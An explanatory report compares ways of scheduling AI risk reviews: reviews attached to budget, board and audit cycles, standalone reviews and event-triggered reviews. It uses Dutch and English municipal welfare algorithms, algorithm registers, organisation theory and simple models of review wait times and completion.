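# Scheduling AI Risk Review: Existing Budget, Board and Audit Cycles or a Separate Process

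## What is an AI risk review, and what are the ways to schedule one?

An AI risk review is a recurring examination of the harm an AI system could do, meant to inform a decision about that system. Governments, businesses that use AI and companies that develop it all carry out such reviews, under names like impact assessment, bias audit or safety evaluation. They can add the review to an existing process, such as the budget, a board meeting, the annual audit or a product release, or give it its own staff and timetable. Few studies compare the two approaches directly, so most of the evidence comes from single cities, laws and companies. In every case, it matters whether the review took place when it was due and whether it changed a decision.

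### A city that ranks welfare files

Nissewaard, a Dutch municipality, must by law check that people on social assistance qualify for it. Until about 2018, its enforcement officers read about 2,300 files a year, spending three hours on each. The municipality then hired Totta Data Lab, a data analysis company. *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*, an August 2020 statement by the municipality's data protection officer, describes the method. The company ran pseudonymised case records through 500 decision trees, built on patterns from earlier fraud cases, and gave every recipient a risk score. One pattern that raised the score combined an age under 51, several missed appointments and more than three signals that the person owned a vehicle. Officers then read only the ten highest-scoring files each quarter, or 40 a year, which cuts the reading from roughly 6,900 hours a year to 120.

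A system like this can single people out for bad reasons, for instance by using a variable that is a proxy for ethnic origin. It can also score unreliably, and the people it selects may never learn why. A municipality can review these risks through any of several processes, each with different decision-makers.

The earliest occasion for a review is the request for money. For *Hoe gemeenten besluiten over algoritmen & mensenrechten*, Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn (2021) interviewed Dutch municipalities on behalf of the country's human rights institute. Most of these municipalities wrote a business case for new software, covering its purpose, public value and financial risks. Some also covered privacy, information security and the effect on citizens. The decision usually lay with the department that wanted the software and ultimately with the municipal secretary, the top civil servant. Most interviewees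 said that they could often buy an application without asking the elected council.

A buyer can refuse to sign the contract for an AI system. Amsterdam's contract terms require a supplier to disclose several aspects of how its algorithm works and to cooperate with an audit, but most of the municipalities that Choi and colleagues interviewed had no special terms for algorithms.

An auditor reviews later and normally can only make recommendations. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* reports that the city's audit office made six recommendations after examining the city's algorithms, including one for detecting welfare fraud, and that the city's executive accepted them all. In England, a committee of councillors can have the power to decide. Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) covers software that rates new claims for housing benefit and council tax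 reduction as low, medium or high risk. Claimants with higher risk ratings must supply more evidence. The council must review the policy every year and take any changes to its Accounts, Audit and Risk Committee. It makes no changes during the year because they would complicate the audit of its housing benefit subsidy.

Amsterdam put a similar system through more stages of review. Its Slimme Check ("smart check") algorithm picked out welfare applications for further investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, a council of citizens and interest groups advised the city in March 2022 to drop the algorithm. An outside researcher gave the same advice in November 2023, after a pilot. The decision was up to the responsible alderman, who stopped the project that month. A committee of the city council then asked for a technical session on the algorithm,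 and the council members later agreed with the alderman.

The last option is a separate board for algorithms. In Enschede, officials can bring hard cases to an ethics committee made up of outsiders. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) describes a stronger version with a written charter, a single entry point for every AI proposal and, if the organisation grants it, the right to veto a project.

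The way a review is scheduled does not change who is legally responsible. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021), a set of parliamentary questions and answers about Nissewaard, places that responsibility first with the municipal executive (the mayor and aldermen). The data protection officer supervises internally, the elected council checks the executive, and the national data protection authority supervises externally.

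### Attached, standalone and event-triggered reviews

An attached review is part of a routine that exists for another purpose, such as a budget round, board meeting, audit or product release. Cherwell's yearly committee paper is an example. A standalone review has its own timetable, staff and forum. For example, a board might re-examine every welfare algorithm each spring, regardless of the budget or audit schedule. An event-triggered review starts in response to a change or an incident rather than on a set date.

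Nissewaard's 2020 ethics assessment was an event-triggered review. In February 2020, a Dutch court criticised SyRI, a government system that, like Nissewaard's, looked for possible benefit fraud, and the press began to compare the two. To calm the unrest, the municipality asked the Utrecht Data School, which runs ethics assessments of data projects, to examine its algorithm.

Any of these reviews can include a gate, a point at which the organisation will not fund, buy or release the AI system until the review is complete. Without a gate, the project continues during the review, though the review may still persuade people.

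Most real arrangements mix the types, because the date, the staff and the forum can each come from a different one. The City of San José, in California, requires an AI review when its staff purchase, configure, develop, use or maintain an AI system. A purchase can therefore set the date of the review, while a specialist, in this case a privacy officer, coordinates it. The city also lists ongoing monitoring of high-risk systems among its processes, which continues after the purchase, and its policy has a clause on incidents.

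Organisations also move from one arrangement to another. Spink and Davis report that the Australian Tax Office first relied on its existing risk and strategy committees and later added a committee dedicated to data and analytics. They also cite three surveys in which between 33% and 55% of respondents said their organisation had a dedicated AI board or committee. These figures do not cover how often the committees meet or whether they follow their own calendar.

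For a company that builds AI, releasing a model is itself an existing routine, with its own deadlines, staff and sign-offs. A risk report issued with each new model is therefore an attached review, even if specialists write it. A report issued every six months, whether or not the company has released anything, is standalone. A developer that releases four models in a year must write four reports under the first schedule and two under the second. A model used only inside the company would not appear in the release reports, and would appear in the half-yearly ones only if the rules require it.

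### Registers, risk committees and safety frameworks

An algorithm register is a published list of the algorithms a public body uses, with their purpose, data and safeguards. The list may be incomplete. In 2021, Amsterdam and Utrecht had put only some of their applications online. A register is not itself a review, but it can show outsiders which systems exist and whether anyone has assessed them.

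A board risk committee is a small group of directors who oversee how management handles risk and report to the full board. The committee can add AI to its agenda alongside credit, safety or cyber risk. The Australian Institute of Company Directors says in *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* that not every organisation needs a dedicated AI body, provided the board can see how the organisation manages its AI.

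A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and addressing severe risks from its models. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish most of these policies. A framework typically specifies which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, when it will test for them, and which results would call for stronger protections.

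### Completion

Completion tells whether an organisation did the reviews it owed, on time and for every system they should cover:

completion = reviews done on time ÷ reviews due

Suppose a city has 20 systems and each needs a review once a year. If it finishes 15 reviews and three of those are late, completion is 12 out of 20, or 60%, because only on-time reviews count. It is usually feasible to count the reviews done, but an outsider often cannot count the reviews due, and sometimes the organisation can't either.

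One obstacle is that nobody has a full list of systems. Rotterdam's audit office found that the city lacked one. People also forget software they no longer think of as an algorithm. When Choi and colleagues asked municipalities what they used, none mentioned valuing homes for property tax, which is generally automated, or monitoring people online. Yet another study from the same period had found that 95% of the municipalities it examined monitored public sources.

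How an agency classifies its systems also affects its completion rate. Under the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template from a group of US public agencies, only medium- and high-risk systems need a full review. An agency that rates more of its systems as low-risk has fewer reviews to complete, so its completion rate can rise without any extra work.

The difficulty is greatest where the organisation itself decides whether a rule applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these audits at 391 employers five months after the law took effect and found 18. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion,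 or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders can't tell which employers owe an audit. The completion rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 employers owed an audit, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

In the study, "null compliance" means that an investigator cannot find an audit but also cannot conclude that its absence is a breach. The employer may use no such tool, have decided that the law does not apply, be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers to keep private.

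Registers can leave the same doubt about a single system. *Civil Affairs*, an entry in the Dutch national Algorithm Register, describes another Nissewaard system, which checks declarations that residents make online. The entry was last changed in September 2025, when the software was still in development, and its impact assessment field is empty. This could mean that no assessment was required, that none was done, or that one was done but not recorded.

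Event-triggered reviews make the count even harder, because each becomes due only when somebody notices the event. An organisation that overlooks its incidents will therefore seem to have no such reviews due.

### Effect

An organisation can complete every review without acting on any of them. Utrecht has its own ethics assessment for digital projects, but *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (Gemeente Utrecht, 2025), the summary of an audit, reports that staff mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms. The effect of a review therefore needs to be measured separately from its completion, by whether it changed a decision and how far. The possible results can be ranked by the size of that change, and most of the examples come from the welfare systems.

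1. Nothing changed. Nissewaard's ethics assessment in 2020 ended without any advice to adjust the system.
2. Paperwork changed. Cherwell's review in 2025 proposed minor edits that left the substance of its policy alone.
3. Safeguards added. Amsterdam's developers removed potentially discriminatory variables after the citizens' council objected to them.
4. Deployment delayed or restricted. A city might hold back a ranking system until it has tested it for bias, or allow its use for only some kinds of case.
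5. System stopped. Nissewaard gave up its algorithm in 2021, and Amsterdam ended Slimme Check after the pilot.

The ladder records what followed a review, but doesn't show that the review caused it. The citizens' council in Amsterdam asked for the fifth rung and got the third. The stop came twenty months later, after a pilot in which the analysis of bias was inconclusive and after the outside researcher's advice, so no one knows how much the council contributed to it. The ladder also misses some effects. A team that expects a strict review may repair its system beforehand, and the review then finds little. A higher rung is not always a better outcome, since stopping a useful and fair system is a loss.

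A review that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because it may mean that the system is safe or that the review was weak. The case of Nissewaard shows how hard it is to tell which. In 2020 the municipality had a privacy assessment, which covered the data in use, whether the analysis needed them and whether the scoring was fair. It also had the ethics assessment, which seems to have been more than a formality. The Utrecht Data School had examined more than 30 municipalities and other public bodies, and Nissewaard was the first that it did not advise to make changes. The data protection officer concluded that the municipality met the requirements.

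A year later TNO, a Dutch research organisation commissioned by the municipality, investigated the same algorithm. TNO found that the program gave different results from the same input, and that outsiders could hardly check whether the company followed rules such as those on transparency. According to the Tweede Kamer record, those conclusions led to the decision to stop. An assessment of which data the program uses can easily miss inconsistent results, which show up when somebody runs it twice on the same data.

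Central Bedfordshire Council, which also scores benefit claims by risk, reviewed its policy in 2016 and noted that the actual scores had fallen outside the forecast. The explanation given to the committee came from the software supplier, which said such variation was quite normal because the forecast was based on a 2011 calculation. That may well have been true, but a committee with no test of its own could not know.

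Some reviews end without a clear answer, and the outcome then depends on the burden of proof. Rotterdam investigated whether its model for re-examining welfare recipients used information related to nationality or origin, such as language skills. It could not rule this out and halted work on an improved version, according to Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*. Amsterdam's alderman reasoned similarly about Slimme Check. A city that required proof of discrimination before acting could have kept the system running after the same inconclusive analysis.

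## What are the arguments for attaching reviews to existing routines and for keeping them separate?

People who want to attach AI risk review to an existing routine argue mainly that the review will then take place and be seen by someone with power, while those who want a separate process argue mainly that the review will then be good enough to matter. Both arguments rely on assumptions about how organisations behave, which organisation theorists studied in companies, schools and hospitals long before AI was an issue. Their work helps predict where each kind of review will go wrong.

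### The case for attachment

A company must close its accounts every year, and a city must pass a budget. If the AI review is part of that work, nobody has to remember when it is due. This assumes the routine is dependable and always includes the AI review. Budgets and accounts are dependable. *Entrainment* (Ancona and Chong, 1992) compares the fiscal year to the cycle of day and night that sets the rhythm of the human body. Planning and performance reviews have no inherent need to be annual, but organisations line them up with the fiscal year anyway. The AI review is less certain to happen every time, because the chair of a budget meeting can postpone it or approve it without scrutiny and the accounts can still be completed.

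Attaching the review to an existing routine also puts it in front of people who can act on it. A board can cancel a project immediately, while a specialist panel may have to write to someone else and wait for a decision. But this helps only if those people pay attention to the risk.

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argues that a company's behaviour depends on which problems and responses its managers focus on, because nobody can attend to everything. Their focus depends more on the situation they are in than on their personal traits. The organisation creates those situations through meetings, reports, budget requests and other procedures, which Ocasio calls channels. Each channel's place, length, agenda and participants affect what people notice. A committee that meets in a factory, for example, is likely to think more about production than it would at headquarters.

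The theory predicts that a budget committee will treat an AI risk as a budget question. Its members will ask what the system costs, what it saves and perhaps what a lawsuit would cost. They are less likely to ask whether it treats two similar claimants differently, because the forms don't include that question and nobody at the table raises it. Time is limited too, since a board that divides three hours evenly among 18 items has ten minutes for AI. But the theory also counts against an isolated AI panel, because its members may study the risks closely while the managers who buy and release the systems attend to other things.

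Ocasio offered a set of concepts and mechanisms rather than a full theory. The field experiments he cites as evidence that situations shape behavior were about littering in parks and parking garages. Almost 25 years later, he wrote that the implicit model had been the large corporation with many divisions. A small city department may have fewer fixed channels. Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara (2018) add that treating channels only as ways to pass on information made strategic change hard to explain, and they give more weight to how people communicate. A persuasive risk officer may therefore get AI onto an agenda that had no place for it.

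Another argument for attaching reviews to existing routines is that whoever approves the spending can refuse it until the risk questions are answered. This works only if the system needs new money at that point. It may not if a supplier adds an AI feature to software the organisation already pays for, or if staff start using a free tool. The argument also assumes that approvers are willing to refuse, which needs evidence.

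Attaching reviews to existing routines also usually seems to take fewer resources. Spink and Davis note that it avoids duplicate processes and uses existing reporting lines and expertise. In a small firm, where the chief executive may be directly responsible for AI, a dedicated body can be unrealistic. However, attaching reviews mostly saves the work of running a separate forum, and someone still has to examine the system. Spink and Davis warn that existing processes work only if the organisation adapts them to the ways AI differs from ordinary software and trains its staff. Otherwise, a review may take fewer resources because it leaves out the difficult part. Nissewaard's privacy assessment, for instance, did not reveal that the program gave inconsistent results.

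Spink and Davis think existing structures can be enough when an organisation uses AI in limited, low-risk ways, has processes that already work well and can adapt, and has an executive who is clearly responsible for AI. In their experience, though, many organisations rely on existing structures only because nobody has made a decision.

Finally, staff may avoid an extra approval if they can. If AI review has its own form and queue, a team can skip both by describing its project as ordinary software, but it can't so easily skip purchasing. Spink and Davis respond to the same worry with nearly the opposite proposal, a dedicated body with a single entry point. The most important factor is probably whether staff need something from the people who run the review, such as money, a contract or access to data. A finance or purchasing department already controls such things, while a new AI body needs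 senior management to give it that power. Spink and Davis also warn that a single body can become a bottleneck as AI use grows, and a long queue gives staff another reason to go around it.

### The case for separation

Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola, in *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative*, argue that once AI use grows past a certain threshold, an organisation needs a separate central function with dedicated staff to govern it. In their account, many organisations manage AI risk by extending their work on privacy, information security and compliance. As they adopt more AI, including agents that act with some independence, the risks become larger and more complex, and departments that each see only their own part can no longer manage them.

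Sethaphanich is a lawyer for AI governance at McDonald's. SchianodiCola works for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and stands to gain if companies follow this advice. The argument may still be right, but that commercial interest makes the threshold important. A firm with three low-risk tools and a bank with three hundred models are easy cases, but most organisations are somewhere in between. The argument is also more about staff than dates, since a central team could still do its reviews as part of the budget round.

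Another argument for a separate process is that reviewing AI takes specialist knowledge. A general committee may not know that a program can give different answers to the same question, or that a model can get worse as the data it receives drifts away from the data its developers used. A group that reviews only AI can build up this knowledge. The existing functions that most often take responsibility for AI each cover only part of the subject. According to a survey that Spink and Davis cite, they are privacy (22%), legal and compliance (22%), IT (17%) and data governance (10%).

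But specialists can also review AI risk within existing routines, without a separate schedule. In *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026) favour building controls into everyday work. They describe a bank that uses a model to decide on credit-limit increases. An early version's decisions had shifted unexpectedly after small changes in the input. The bank's analysts now document whether the training data is complete and recent, how the model treats customers near the cut-off, and whether it disadvantages certain groups. The model goes live only after an independent model-risk unit has checked the document and internal audit has verified that staff followed the steps.

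Separation may also protect the time for a review, since urgent matters can displace important ones in a shared meeting. Ancona and Chong describe experiments in which groups with short time limits worked faster but produced lower quality, partly because they cut out disagreement. If the same happens in committees, a ten-minute review will lose the objections that make it useful. However, the experiments used simple laboratory tasks, and separate meetings can also be neglected. Their members have other jobs, and Ocasio's theory predicts that they will attend less when those jobs demand more. A board can cancel a separate AI meeting in a busy month with little noticeable effect, while it still has to deal with the accounts.

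Independence matters because people tend to judge their own plans too favourably. Spink and Davis see a potential conflict of interest when an IT team both installs AI and oversees it, and they want someone other than the delivery team to approve a system. A separate body can provide independent approval, but only if its members can disagree without being penalised. Ocasio gives the example of a board's pay committee, which the chief executive may influence without being a member or attending the meeting. An AI committee that reports to the executive who sponsored the system could have the same problem. Conversely, an outside auditor can be independent while working to the company's annual schedule. Independence therefore depends more on who appoints, pays and can overrule the reviewers than on whether they have their own timetable.

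The argument from timing, by contrast, does require a separate schedule. Suppliers update AI systems when it suits them, so a review tied to the fiscal year can come at the wrong moment. Ancona and Chong took the term entrainment from biology, where it describes one rhythm adjusting to another. Activities within an organisation adjust to each other in a similar way, which makes them easier to coordinate but hard to reschedule, because each depends on the others. People also start to work towards fixed dates. Sales staff, for example, close deals in the last quarter so that the deals count towards that year's bonus.

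The theory predicts that an annual review attached to an existing routine will be regular and hard to reschedule, and that teams will tidy up their systems just before it. A standalone review could follow the technology more closely. But the parts of an organisation must also coordinate their schedules with each other, and Ancona and Chong expect this to conflict with keeping pace with the technology. A panel that meets whenever a supplier releases a new version may find the lawyers busy with the annual report.

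They also expect the first rhythm to last. In one experiment, groups kept their original pace even when they later had more or less time. This complicates the compromise Spink and Davis recommend to most organisations, which is to start with a dedicated body and move its work into ordinary management as the organisation gains experience. Moving the work may be harder than starting the body, so the founders should plan early for the calendar the work will eventually join. Zellmer-Bruhn, Waller and Ancona (2004), in *The Effect of Temporal Entrainment on the Ability of Teams to Change*, are more hopeful, because shared rhythms include pauses that managers can use to change a routine, although a pause alone isn't enough.

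Following an external cycle helps an organisation only if it is the right cycle. *An Entrainment-Based Model of Temporal Organizational Fit, Misfit, and Performance* similarly links a mismatch between an organisation's cycles and those of its environment to inefficiency. Both papers offer hypotheses, so they don't show how often a fiscal-year schedule does harm. The right review schedule also depends on the AI system. Lanzolla and colleagues distinguish models with fixed rules and parameters from those that keep learning in use. An annual check may suit a fixed model in a stable setting, but a model that keeps learning can change considerably between checks.

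There is weak evidence that dedicated bodies help. Spink and Davis cite a survey in which organisations with an AI governance committee reported fewer problems in developing AI systems. They also cite research finding that larger AI governance programmes are more likely to have such a committee, so the committee may just reflect more staff and money. Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that the effectiveness of AI governance depends on context.

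### Reviews as ritual

Both sides have so far assumed that a procedure affects the work it covers, which Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave reasons to doubt in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations adopt many procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. Having these procedures brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. They often fit the work badly because they apply general rules to particular cases. Strict enforcement would expose the misfit, and dropping the procedure would damage the organisation's reputation. The organisation therefore keeps the procedure without making the work follow it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

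Decoupling lasts because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith. Close inspection could uncover embarrassing failures, so organisations inspect as little as they can and turn inspection into a ceremony. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that AI risk reviews will usually be completed but have little effect wherever outsiders reward an organisation for having a review but can't judge its quality. An attached review may shrink to a standard paragraph in the budget papers, and a standalone one may become a committee that never refuses anything. Meyer and Rowan expect more of this decoupling between formal procedures and actual work where results are hard to evaluate, as in schools, than where customers can inspect the product, as with cars. The results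 of a good AI risk review are very hard to evaluate because they are harms that did not happen.

Outsiders have begun to treat an AI-specific committee as a sign of maturity, which gives firms a reason to set one up for appearance. Spink and Davis report that Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms. It associated the most mature firms with clear accountability for AI, including an AI-specific committee or council. Spink and Davis also warn of "AI governance theatre".

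One of Meyer and Rowan's observations points to a risk of attaching reviews to existing routines. American state governments often insisted on evaluating special programmes in welfare and education, but ordinarily did not evaluate programmes they funded routinely. AI systems may be treated the same way, with close scrutiny while they are new and have their own budget line, and little once they are part of normal operations.

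Decoupling can happen in good faith. Meyer and Rowan point out that committed staff often make things work informally. A developer who removes a biased variable after talking to a colleague has reduced the risk, even if the change never appears in the official review.

In *The Audit Society*, Power describes how auditing in the United Kingdom and North America has spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, which he attributes to political demands. The subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, expresses the concern that an audit can reassure people without finding out much. An auditor could confirm that an organisation has a review procedure and that someone signed each form on time without ever running the AI system.

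If Power is right, attaching AI review to an audit will favour whatever leaves a paper trail, and teams will learn to write good documents. A reviewer can counter this by testing the system's output, since it would be much harder for a team to pass such a test with paperwork alone. Lanzolla and colleagues describe risk teams that ran 100 existing client files through a new lending model. Managers who knew the clients then compared its recommendations with their own, and the developers investigated the differences before launch.

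Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* challenges Power's account but acknowledges how widely its terms have spread. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics with a model of how audit trails shape organisations.

### How long a system waits for review

Suppose an organisation holds a review every T months and new AI systems arrive evenly over time. A system that arrives just after a review waits almost T months, and one that arrives just before the next review waits hardly at all. On average:

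average wait = T/2

If new systems become ready at evenly spread times through the year, they wait an average of six months for an annual review and about six weeks for a quarterly one. An organisation that requires a review before launch has to delay the launch by that long, while one that doesn't runs the system unreviewed in the meantime.

In practice, systems don't arrive evenly through the year, so moving an annual review to a better time can shorten the wait more than adding a second review. Suppose departments buy all their AI in the first month of the budget year and the annual review takes place just before that month. The average wait is then 11.5 months. Adding a second review halfway through the year would cut it to 5.5 months, while moving the single review to the end of the buying month would cut it to about two weeks.

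Missed reviews add to the wait. If each review takes place with probability c, regardless of whether the last one did, then:

average wait = T/2 + T(1 − c)/c

If a quarterly review takes place only 40% of the time, the average wait for a review is 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 months, the same as for an annual review that always takes place. A standalone schedule with more frequent reviews can therefore lose its whole speed advantage if people don't keep to it.

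Systems also change after their first review. If a supplier changes a system every two months, six versions are in use over a year. An annual review covers one of them, and quarterly reviews cover four at most. Monthly reviews cover all six, but each one twice, which wastes effort unless the data or the users have also changed. These counts don't reflect the size of each change, which can range from fixing a spelling mistake to replacing the whole model.

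### Reviews that start with a change

An event-triggered review deals with this directly. Suppose that a trigger catches a share p of the changes at once and the rest wait for the next scheduled review. The average wait is then:

average wait = (1 − p)T/2

| Scheduled review | No trigger | Trigger catches half | Trigger catches three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
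| Every 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | about 3 weeks |
| Every 3 months | 1.5 months | about 3 weeks | about 11 days |

An annual review with a trigger that catches three-quarters of changes has the same average wait as a quarterly review without one. However, the changes that the trigger misses wait six months on average and up to a year, while no change waits more than three months under the quarterly schedule. If the trigger tends to miss the most dangerous changes, the quarterly review is safer.

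The formula also assumes that the review starts immediately. If it takes d months to start, the average wait becomes pd + (1 − p)T/2. With an annual review and a trigger that catches three-quarters of changes, a one-month delay raises the average wait from 1.5 months to 2.25.

A trigger depends on good cues, because someone has to notice the event first. Ancona and Chong give the example of jet-lagged travellers, who take longer to adjust if they stay in their hotel rooms because they miss the outdoor cues to the new time zone. For an AI system, the cues can come from the supplier's update notices or from automated monitors. Lanzolla and colleagues describe monitors that continuously compare a system's results with fixed limits and flag deviations for people to review.

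A trigger that goes off too often causes other problems. The stock exchange company Nasdaq uses AI to look for suspicious trading, and the system can raise hundreds of alerts per second. Lanzolla and colleagues report that surges in alerts can overwhelm staff and lead to errors. At a global bank, a fraud-detection system made technically sound predictions, but some alerts went to the wrong team and others stayed open because nobody clearly owned the next step. The bank improved its handling of alerts by mapping the process and deciding who could close an alert and who had to escalate it. These transaction alerts are far more frequent than changes to an AI system, but a review trigger needs a clear owner for the same reasons.

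People can also disagree about whether a trigger applies. A team that wants to avoid a review may call its change minor. Spink and Davis therefore want proposals sent to a central body based on triggers that staff understand and others can verify. Their examples are potential for serious harm to customers, use of sensitive data and automation of significant decisions. The same approach could cover a new model version, a new group of users or an incident. AI developers also write triggers into their safety frameworks.

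Small changes can add up without ever triggering a review. Suppose a rule requires a review when an update lowers a system's accuracy by five percentage points. Six updates in a year that each lower it by three points would reduce accuracy by 18 points without triggering one. The organisation could avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it reviewed instead of the previous version. Scheduled reviews also catch gradual changes and limit how long any missed change can go unreviewed.

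### Completion and effect together

Fast reviews are of little use if they never change a decision. The share of due reviews that change a decision is:

share that changes a decision = completion × effect rate

The effect rate here is the share of completed reviews that change a decision. The following figures are invented.

| | Completion | Effect rate | Share that changes a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
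| Attached review | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Standalone review | 40% | 20% | 8% |

For every 1,000 reviews due, reviews attached to existing routines change 45 decisions and standalone reviews change 80, even though more than half of the standalone reviews miss their deadlines. An organisation that tracks only completion would wrongly choose the attached arrangement.

The attached review would change more decisions than the standalone one if the standalone review's completion rate fell below 22.5% or its effect rate fell below 11.25%, or if the attached review's effect rate rose above about 8.9%. Raising the attached review's completion rate wouldn't be enough, because even at 100% it would change only 5% of decisions. When a routine already takes place reliably, improving the attached review therefore depends on making it more effective.

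By the same figures, attached reviews change one decision for every 20 completed, and standalone reviews change one for every five. Standalone reviews therefore cost less per changed decision, as long as each one costs less than four times as much as an attached review.

These calculations count every changed decision equally, whether the organisation added a warning or stopped a harmful system. They also assume that the effect rate would stay the same if more reviews took place. But a specialist team that can finish only 40% of its reviews may sensibly start with the most worrying systems. Its effect rate would then be high partly because of that choice, and would fall as the team reviewed the rest.

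The two arrangements can also be combined. If specialists reviewed systems as part of a dependable routine, and the 90% completion rate and the 20% effect rate both held, 18% of due reviews would change a decision. But the specialists would have to complete more than twice as many reviews as before, so the organisation would probably have to hire more of them or accept less thorough work.

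## Do cities complete their algorithm registers and technology reviews?

Cities have generally found it easier to start an algorithm register than to complete it. The Dutch national register grew from 109 entries in 2022 to more than 1,400 in 2026, but nobody knows how many algorithms are still missing, and two of the country's ten largest cities had listed none by September 2025. San Diego instead made review compulsory and gave the work to a separate board. Almost a year after the law passed, none of the roughly 300 technologies it covered had completed the process. There is even less evidence that these efforts have had an effect. Dutch cities have dropped several algorithms, but apparently none because of a register entry.

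### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first two city registers together in September 2020. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reports that Amsterdam's first entries included systems that monitor parking, sort the problems residents report and rank reports of illegal holiday rentals for investigation. Helsinki's were mostly chatbots. Both cities planned to add more that autumn. The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* reports that Amsterdam's register would eventually include all the city's algorithms.

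A register entry can be quite detailed. The City of Helsinki's entry *Oodi’s book recommendation service Obotti* covers a chatbot that suggests books at the central library. It lists the datasets, explains how the software matches a reader's interests to the catalogue, and has sections on discrimination, human oversight and risk. The risk rating is low, since the main danger is a poor recommendation. Staff could also train the bot to make offensive suggestions, so it accepts only keywords it already knows, and only designated librarians may train it. The entry names the supplier, HeadAI, and a contact person at the library. It doesn't identify who rated the risk or give the date of the rating, so a reader can't tell whether anyone has reviewed it since.

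*Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* (Wray, 2022) reports that each city had seven entries in its register in December 2022. Helsinki now has nine, listed in *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* (City of Helsinki). Eight are chatbots, one of them no longer in use, and the ninth manages library stock. The entries have no dates, but some look old. The stock system has been running since May 2019, yet its entry still describes it as in the deployment phase. None of the nine summaries mentions generative AI.

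The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the register as constantly updated and covering all the AI systems the city currently uses. If that is right, the register is complete, but outsiders can't easily check because they have no second list to compare it with. Mikko Rusama, then Helsinki's chief digital officer, told Wray in 2022 that the city had few uses of AI and that EU privacy law strictly limited the use of data for sensitive ones. That could explain why the register contains so few systems that would worry anyone.

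The researchers Cath and Jansen, in a 2021 critique that Wray quotes, were more suspicious. They thought registers could work, but called the existing ones "unbearably light" and warned that cities might leave out their more sensitive systems. That would make the registers "ethics theatre", much like the ceremonial inspections that Meyer and Rowan described. The criticism fits Helsinki's list better than Amsterdam's, which by 2022 included a programme on serious crime and another that looked for early signs of poverty.

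Amsterdam acknowledged gaps in its register. Its data ethicist, Douwe Schmidt, said that the city had many hidden algorithms, meaning decision rules buried in ordinary software, and that finding and explaining them took a lot of staff time. He defended the early launch, saying that public bodies tend to publish only what they are completely sure of because they fear criticism, whereas Amsterdam had published an unfinished version so that outsiders could say what was missing. The register had also helped persuade colleagues that they should document their algorithms in a uniform way, but neither Schmidt nor Rusama pointed to a system that the city had altered or withdrawn because of its entry.

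### The Dutch national register

When the Dutch parliament asked for a national algorithm register, the interior ministry involved Amsterdam from the start because of the city's experience. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) says the city's register merged into the national one on 1 January 2025, which reduced Amsterdam's management costs. Public bodies write their own entries, and listing is voluntary.

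The number of entries in the Algorithm Register has grown faster each year. The first two counts below come from Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*. The third comes from a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The fourth comes from *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, and the last from the register itself.

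| Date | Entries | Added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 | |
| Mid-February 2024 | 291 | 13 |
| 1 January 2025 | 675 | 37 |
| 4 September 2025 | 1,074 | 49 |
| Early March 2026 | 1,424 | 58 |

The ministry aims for 1,600 entries in 2026. Reaching that from March would take about 18 new entries a month, less than a third of the recent pace, so the target requires little from the organisations that still have algorithms to list.

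Nobody knows what share of all algorithms 1,600 would be. In 2023 a member of parliament asked how many high-risk algorithms central government used. According to the records of the Tweede Kamer, the government answered that it did not know and expected the register to provide this information. But a register can't show what is missing from it. In *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), Open State Foundation called the promise of a complete register in 2025 unattainable, put progress after two years at 2%, and complained that public bodies were waiting for each other to take the lead.

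Rotterdam is one of the few places where the register can be compared with a separate count of algorithms. The city's audit office identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms, while the register had 18 entries in September 2025. Even if all 18 were among those the audit office identified, the register would cover at most 30% of them.

Many organisations have listed few algorithms. In April 2026 the register had over 1,300 entries from more than 500 organisations, an average of fewer than three each. Amsterdam alone had listed 66 by September 2025. A small water board may have only two or three algorithms to report, but a large city almost certainly has more.

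Entries can also omit the review itself. In the March 2026 copy of the Algorithm Register, seven of the ten most recently changed entries had an empty field for the impact assessment. Six of those were in a category for less important algorithms, but the seventh, a system to improve the quality of address data in the population register, was in the high-impact category. Ten of 1,424 entries are too few to give a reliable rate, and in an earlier copy the first ten entries all recorded a privacy assessment.

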